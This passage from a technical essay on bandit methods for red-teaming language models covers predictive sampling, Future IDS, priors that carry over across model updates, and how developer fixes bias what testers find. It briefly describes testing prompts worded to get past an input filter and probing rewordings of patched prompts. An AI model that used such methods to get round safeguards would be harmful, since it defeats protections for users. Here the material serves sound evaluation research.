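Thompson sampling can also waste tests on learning things that will soon stop being true. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins, each of which pays $1 for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and before each new toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with another coin from the bag. One toss reveals which kind of coin it was, but that coin will probably be replaced before the next toss.

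The best plan is to toss the first coin every time, for 99 cents per toss. Thompson sampling draws a value for the second coin, and at least 49.5% of the time that value is 1, which is higher than 0.99. So it tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss. The loss is much larger if there are many coins like the second one and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. Thompson sampling then nearly always draws a 1 for at least one of these coins, and earns at most 2 cents per toss.

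Liu and colleagues call the missing consideration information durability, which is how much a learner can infer from a result now about later results. Several versions of Thompson sampling discount old results, use only a recent window of results or restart when they detect a change. These can better estimate the current payout rates, but they still explore as if new knowledge would last. All of them would sometimes toss the second coin.

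Predictive sampling changes what the learner draws from the posterior. At each step, it does the following:

1. Draw a complete sequence of future results for every option.
2. Compute what each option would be expected to pay now if that future were the true one.
3. Pick the option with the highest expected payment.

The second coin's future results give little information about its present state, because a different coin will probably produce the next result. The estimate in step 2 therefore stays between 0.245 and 0.755 whatever future the learner draws, and predictive sampling always tosses the first coin. If nothing ever changes, an endless sequence of future results reveals each option's true average, so predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

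Between these extremes, the amount of exploration depends on how quickly scores change. Liu and colleagues model drifting scores with a number γ between 0 and 1, the share of a score's current deviation from its long-run average that carries over to the next step. Suppose an option's average score varies over time with a standard deviation of 1, and single results have noise of the same size. For an untried option, Thompson sampling draws estimates with a standard deviation of 1. Predictive sampling reduces this to 0.75 if γ is 0.9 and to 0.07 if γ is 0.1, so it hardly explores the option when its score changes quickly. In simulations with two options and γ between 0.1 and 0.9, predictive sampling scored higher than Thompson sampling in every combination tested.

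The regret bound depends on predictive information, which is how much each round's results add to what the past reveals about the future. In a bandit that never changes, this adds up to a fixed total, and the bound grows with √T as before. In one that keeps changing, the total keeps growing, so the bound grows in proportion to T. The paper also constructs a changing bandit in which every rule's regret grows in proportion to T, so no rule can avoid this growth in every changing bandit.

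The bound is too weak to be useful for red-teaming. For example, a tester might have ten unrelated prompts. Each prompt's failure probability is one of two equally likely values, with a 1% chance of being redrawn before every test. The bound then limits the average loss to about 1.3 failures per test, but no rule can lose more than one.

Predictive sampling would not run the probe in the A and B example either, because the probe is not the best choice in any imagined future. The method avoids using prompts to gather information that will go out of date, but like Thompson sampling, it never picks a poor option just to learn about the others.

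### Future IDS

Song and colleagues change the target of IDS instead. Their rule, Future IDS, values information about the worst prompt at each of the remaining tests and gives no credit for information that helps only with the current one. If A*_s is the worst prompt at test s, the rule for test t of n chooses the probabilities π(x) that maximize

Σ π(x)p(x) + σ√(2K Σ π(x) I(A*_{t+1}, …, A*_n; Y_x)).

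Here p(x) is the expected failure probability of prompt x, K is the number of prompts, and σ bounds the noise in the labels. If labels are between 0 and 1 and information is measured in nats, σ can be 1/2. As with ordinary IDS, the tester never needs to randomize among more than two prompts.

The rule adds an information bonus to the expected failures because the usual ratio can be undefined when the model changes. If a tester already knows the current version's worst prompt, the information gain about it is zero and the ratio is undefined, even if the next version's worst prompt is still unknown.

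In the paper's simplest example, each round is independent of earlier ones. Before each round, the two options' reward probabilities are set at random to either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4, with equal chance. The first option's average reward is therefore 0.35 and the second's is 0.30. Because nothing the learner observes can help in later rounds, Future IDS assigns no value to information and always picks the first option, averaging 0.35 per round. Thompson sampling picks each option half the time and averages 0.325.

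Ordinary IDS does only slightly better, at 0.3294 per round. A result from the second option gives 0.035 bits about which option is best in that round, compared with 0.008 bits from the first. IDS therefore picks the second option 41% of the time, even though the information is useless by the time it arrives.

The size of the bonus also affects which option IDS picks. Song and colleagues simulated ordinary IDS with an additive bonus like the one in Future IDS, except that it rewards information about the current best option. In the memoryless example, this version would pick the second option every time and earn only 0.30. The simulations may therefore understate how well the usual ratio form would do.

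#### The regret bound and its proof

Expected regret under Future IDS is at most

2σ√(2K × n × H(A*_1, …, A*_n)),

where H is the entropy of the whole list of worst prompts. Thompson sampling has the same bound without the factor of 2, so the advantage of Future IDS, like that of ordinary IDS, has to come from examples and simulations.

The proof compares the two rules on each test. An earlier result limits the regret of Thompson sampling to a bonus of the same form, but based on information about the current worst prompt. Future IDS chooses the lowest possible value of regret minus future bonus, so its value is no higher than the value for Thompson sampling. Putting these together gives

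regret of Future IDS ≤ its own future bonus + (current bonus of Thompson sampling − future bonus of Thompson sampling).

Summed over all tests, the first term is at most σ√(2KnH), by the same argument as for ordinary IDS, because the tester cannot learn more about the list than its entropy. The difference in brackets reflects the information Thompson sampling gives about the current worst prompt that the rest of the list would not reveal. This is at most the entropy of the current entry given the later entries. These conditional entropies add up to the entropy of the whole list, so the second term has the same bound as the first, which gives the factor of 2.

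The bound depends on how often the worst prompt changes, so an update that leaves it in place adds little to the bound. If every update replaces the worst prompt completely, each version needs many tests before the bound falls below the number of tests. With updates at known times, this takes about 920 tests per version for 100 unrelated prompts and about 13,800 for 1,000.

#### A poor choice that reveals the next version's best one

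In the paper's second example, a learner has six options and 100 rounds, with one change halfway. Before the change, one of the first five options gives an average reward of 0.9 and the other four give 0.4. The sixth is never the best, but its average reward is 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7, depending on which option will be the best after the change. That option then gives a reward of 3.0, and the others give 0.5.

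Future IDS spends some early rounds on the sixth option and takes longer to find the best of the first five. After the change, it finds the new best option almost immediately and has nearly zero regret for the remaining 50 rounds. Thompson sampling and ordinary IDS do not choose the sixth option for its information and have to search again after the change.

The example favours planning ahead, since a wrong choice loses 2.5 per round after the change and only 0.5 before it. The sixth option also takes unusually few tests to measure. Its results have a standard deviation of 0.1, so two tests bring the standard error down to half the gap between neighbouring values. With yes-or-no labels, the same precision could take about 50 tests, the whole first phase.

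A red-teamer might sometimes have a weaker version of this opportunity. Suppose developers plan to remove an input filter. Prompts worded to get past the filter may rarely cause failures today, but they would show how the model behind it responds. These prompts could be worth testing before the update if the filter hides the weaknesses that will matter most afterwards.

#### What Future IDS leaves out

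Future IDS accounts for whether knowledge will last, but not for how many tests will use it. In the A and B example, if at least one more test remains on the current version, the probe gives a full bit of information about the future list, whatever happens at the update. With σ = 1/2, Future IDS then always runs the probe. If the update is certain to redraw the answer and only one test remains before it, running the probe loses 0.35 to gain 0.2.

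If the update comes right after the current test, Future IDS stops using the probe once q exceeds about 0.6, whether the next version will get two tests or a hundred. Under the simple formula, the limit is 0.125 for two tests and 0.98 for a hundred. A tester who knows the schedule can therefore improve on Future IDS by multiplying the expected gain by the number of tests that will benefit.

Computing the rule exactly is also impractical for most problems, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of remaining tests. Song and colleagues trained a small language model with the GPT-2 architecture on simulated bandits to predict the rewards and the best options over the next few rounds, and used these predictions to estimate the information gain. In one test, rounds came in pairs, and choosing a poor option in the first round revealed the best option in the second.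 The trained rule learned to choose the poor option first. This strategy earns 1.31 per pair on average, compared with 0.83 for choosing the option with the higher expected reward in the first round and guessing in the second.

The trained rule looked at most five rounds ahead. In a harder test, where the revealing option gave noisy results, a five-round window worked better than a shorter one because the rule started gathering information earlier. A red-teamer who runs hundreds of tests per version would need a much longer window, or would have to treat each version, rather than each test, as one round. The approach also needs many simulated examples of how the environment changes. A tester can generate these for an artificial bandit, but nobody has an equally reliable way to simulate how updates change a language model.

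### Carrying a failure predictor over to a new version

After an update, the tester could discard the old failure predictor or keep using it unchanged. A better option is usually to split each effect in the predictor into two parts:

weight of feature j in version v = shared weight of j + difference for version v.

Results from every version help estimate the shared weights, but only results from version v directly measure how that version differs from them. The tester can start close to the old predictions if these differences have been small in past updates, but should start with a wide range of possible values if they have been large.

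The drifting-score model of Liu and colleagues gives a rule for widening this range. Suppose a weight had a mean of μ and a variance of V before the update, and its shared value is c. After the update,

new mean = (1 − γ)c + γμ, and new variance = γ²V + δ²,

where γ is now the share of the old difference that survives an update, and δ is the standard deviation of the new random change. Suppose the effect of encoding on the log-odds of failure was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its shared value is 0.5. With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.6, the new estimate is 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.65. The tester still expects encoding to help, but is much less sure how much. IDS can then use this wider posterior as usual, and the added uncertainty gives it more reason to explore.

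Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows γ and δ. A tester has to estimate them from past updates, and two or three updates are too few to do so precisely. Minor updates and changes of generation probably need different values, because much more carried over in *JevBreak* than between generations of Gemma. The tester should apply the widening once per update instead of once per test, because the model does not change between updates. Windows and discounts are more useful when developers do not announce changes.

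#### Placing the new version with a few probes

A few fresh tests can show how much safer or riskier the new version is overall. Suppose the old predictor gives 20 prompts a failure probability of 50% each, and 4 of them fail on the new version. The log-odds of failure have fallen from 0 to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the update shifted every prompt's log-odds by the same amount, a prompt that used to fail 80% of the time now fails 50% of the time, and one that used to fail 20% of the time now fails 6%.

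With only 20 tests, the shift has a standard error of about 0.56, so the first of those two estimates could easily be 36% or 64%. The calculation also cannot detect a change in the ranking of prompts, so the probes should cover the main topics and tactics. If encoded prompts fail more often than the shifted predictor predicts and fictional ones less often, the tester can adjust for those differences separately.

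Researchers already use older models' results in this way to predict benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their predictor adds an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-two correction for how the two interact. To imitate a new release, they trained it only on models released before the target, revealed a few of the target's scores at random and predicted the rest. They repeated this for 27 models:

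| Revealed scores | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because the researchers counted the error on each revealed score as zero. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten makes 40% of the errors zero, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

In the same study, predictions for the newest third of models were better after training on the middle third than on the oldest third. Predictions got worse when models whose scores closely tracked the target's were removed from the training set, but removing models from the target's developer had no clear effect. A red-teamer might therefore learn more about a new version from another company's recent model with a similar failure pattern than from a much older version of the same model.

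These are total benchmark scores, which average over many questions. Predicting whether a particular prompt will fail is harder, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that even the rank-two pattern may not hold for future models.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) works with single questions and is closer to what a red-teamer needs. It fits a Bayesian factor model, a kind of low-rank model, to older models' right and wrong answers. The accompanying data cover more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. The method uses each answer from a new model to help choose the next question, aiming for the narrowest possible confidence interval for that model's overall score. A red-teamer could fit the same kind of model to failures but would need a different selection rule to find them.

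A simpler way to carry knowledge over is to keep a list of old failures. *CART* (2026) describes a red-teaming system that follows up weaknesses as they appear, keeps complete records and can retest past failures when the model changes. For every model that had a baseline, the system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts did. This shows that adapting the tests is useful, but does not measure how well results from one version of a model apply to the next.

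Old results should guide the new tests without replacing them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concluded that relying on the previous release's assessment is unsafe even after a minor upgrade.

### When developers fix what testers find

All of these methods assume that the tester's choices don't affect the updates. Song and colleagues draw the whole sequence of environments from a prior that the learner knows, and the learner's choices don't change the sequence. Liu and colleagues assume that rewards change in the same way whichever option the learner picks. Red-teaming often breaks this assumption because its purpose is to get developers to fix what testers report.

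The regret bound for Future IDS does not cover this case. Its proof uses the entropy of a single list of worst prompts to limit the regret, so the list must stay the same under any selection rule. If developers fix whichever prompt is reported, reporting prompt A produces a different list than reporting prompt B.

In some older bandit models, picking an option can change its reward, but Liu and colleagues describe this change as depending only on how often the learner has picked that option. A fix to a tested model, by contrast, follows a reported failure, may come weeks later, and can also affect related prompts that nobody tested.

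Counting failures can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the model fails on 60% of prompts from family A and 20% from family B. The tester has 10 tests on this version and 20 on the next, and the developers will completely fix whichever family the tester tries first.

| First family tested | Failures before the update | Failures after the update | Total | Weakness left in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
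| A | 6 | 4 | 10 | B, at 20% |
| B | 2 | 12 | 14 | A, at 60% |

Starting with B finds four more failures in total, but it leaves users exposed to the worse weakness for longer. Regret measured against the worst prompt on each version gives the opposite ranking to total failures, with 0 for starting with A and 4 for starting with B. A tester whose discoveries lead to fixes therefore needs a different goal, such as the number of failures that users would encounter after the update.

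Developers are more likely to fix a failure that someone reported than one that nobody noticed, so the reported prompts are a biased sample of those that still cause failures. The tester can record which prompts the developers saw and use this as a feature in the predictor. Testing new rewordings of the reported prompts helps show how far a fix extends. If 3 of 30 reported prompts still cause failures but 18 of 30 rewordings do, the developers have mostly blocked the exact wording and left the weakness in place.

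#### A bandit that retrains its target

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, built a system in which the selected failures do change the tested model. The model was a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, which reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In each round, the system does the following:

1. A language model writes new sentence pairs, and the system keeps those that the classifier gets wrong.
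2. Three other language models check the intended answers, and the system discards any pair on which they do not all agree with the intended answer.
3. A clustering program groups the remaining errors into failure modes.
4. A bandit chooses which failure modes to use for retraining, within a fixed budget.
5. The system retrains the classifier on a mixture of the chosen errors and its original training data.

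The bandit's reward is the improvement on a fixed set of difficult examples, minus penalties for lost accuracy on ordinary examples and for the amount of data used. Leaving a weakness in place to find again later therefore adds nothing to the reward. Kazoom and colleagues note that retraining "changes the environment observed by the curator" (the bandit), because the next round's errors come from the retrained classifier.

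They compared several ways of choosing failure modes on the benchmark SNLI, where the original classifier had an accuracy of 88.48%:

| Choice of failure modes | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 89.70% |
| Those where the classifier was least certain | 90.45% |
| Bandit kept fixed after the first round | 91.20% |
| Bandit updated after every round | 92.60% |
| Oracle that retrains on each mode separately to measure its value | 93.40% |

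Updating the bandit after every round raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points compared with keeping it fixed, which suggests that the most useful failures changed as the classifier did. Checking what the retraining had damaged also mattered, since accuracy was only 90.54% without the original training data in the mixture. The table has no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

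The bandit explores by choosing failure modes at random, with probabilities that it learns, and does not calculate information gain. It gives every failure mode chosen in a round the same reward, so it needs several rounds to distinguish a useful mode from one that was only chosen alongside it. Each round requires a full retraining, which takes little compute for a classifier with 125 million parameters but a lot for a large language model. An outside red-teamer could not run this loop, because only the developers control the retraining.

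The paper's theory does not provide the missing guarantee either, because it does not bound regret. It bounds only how far the mixture of training data can move in one round and how much noisy rewards can distort the bandit's choices.
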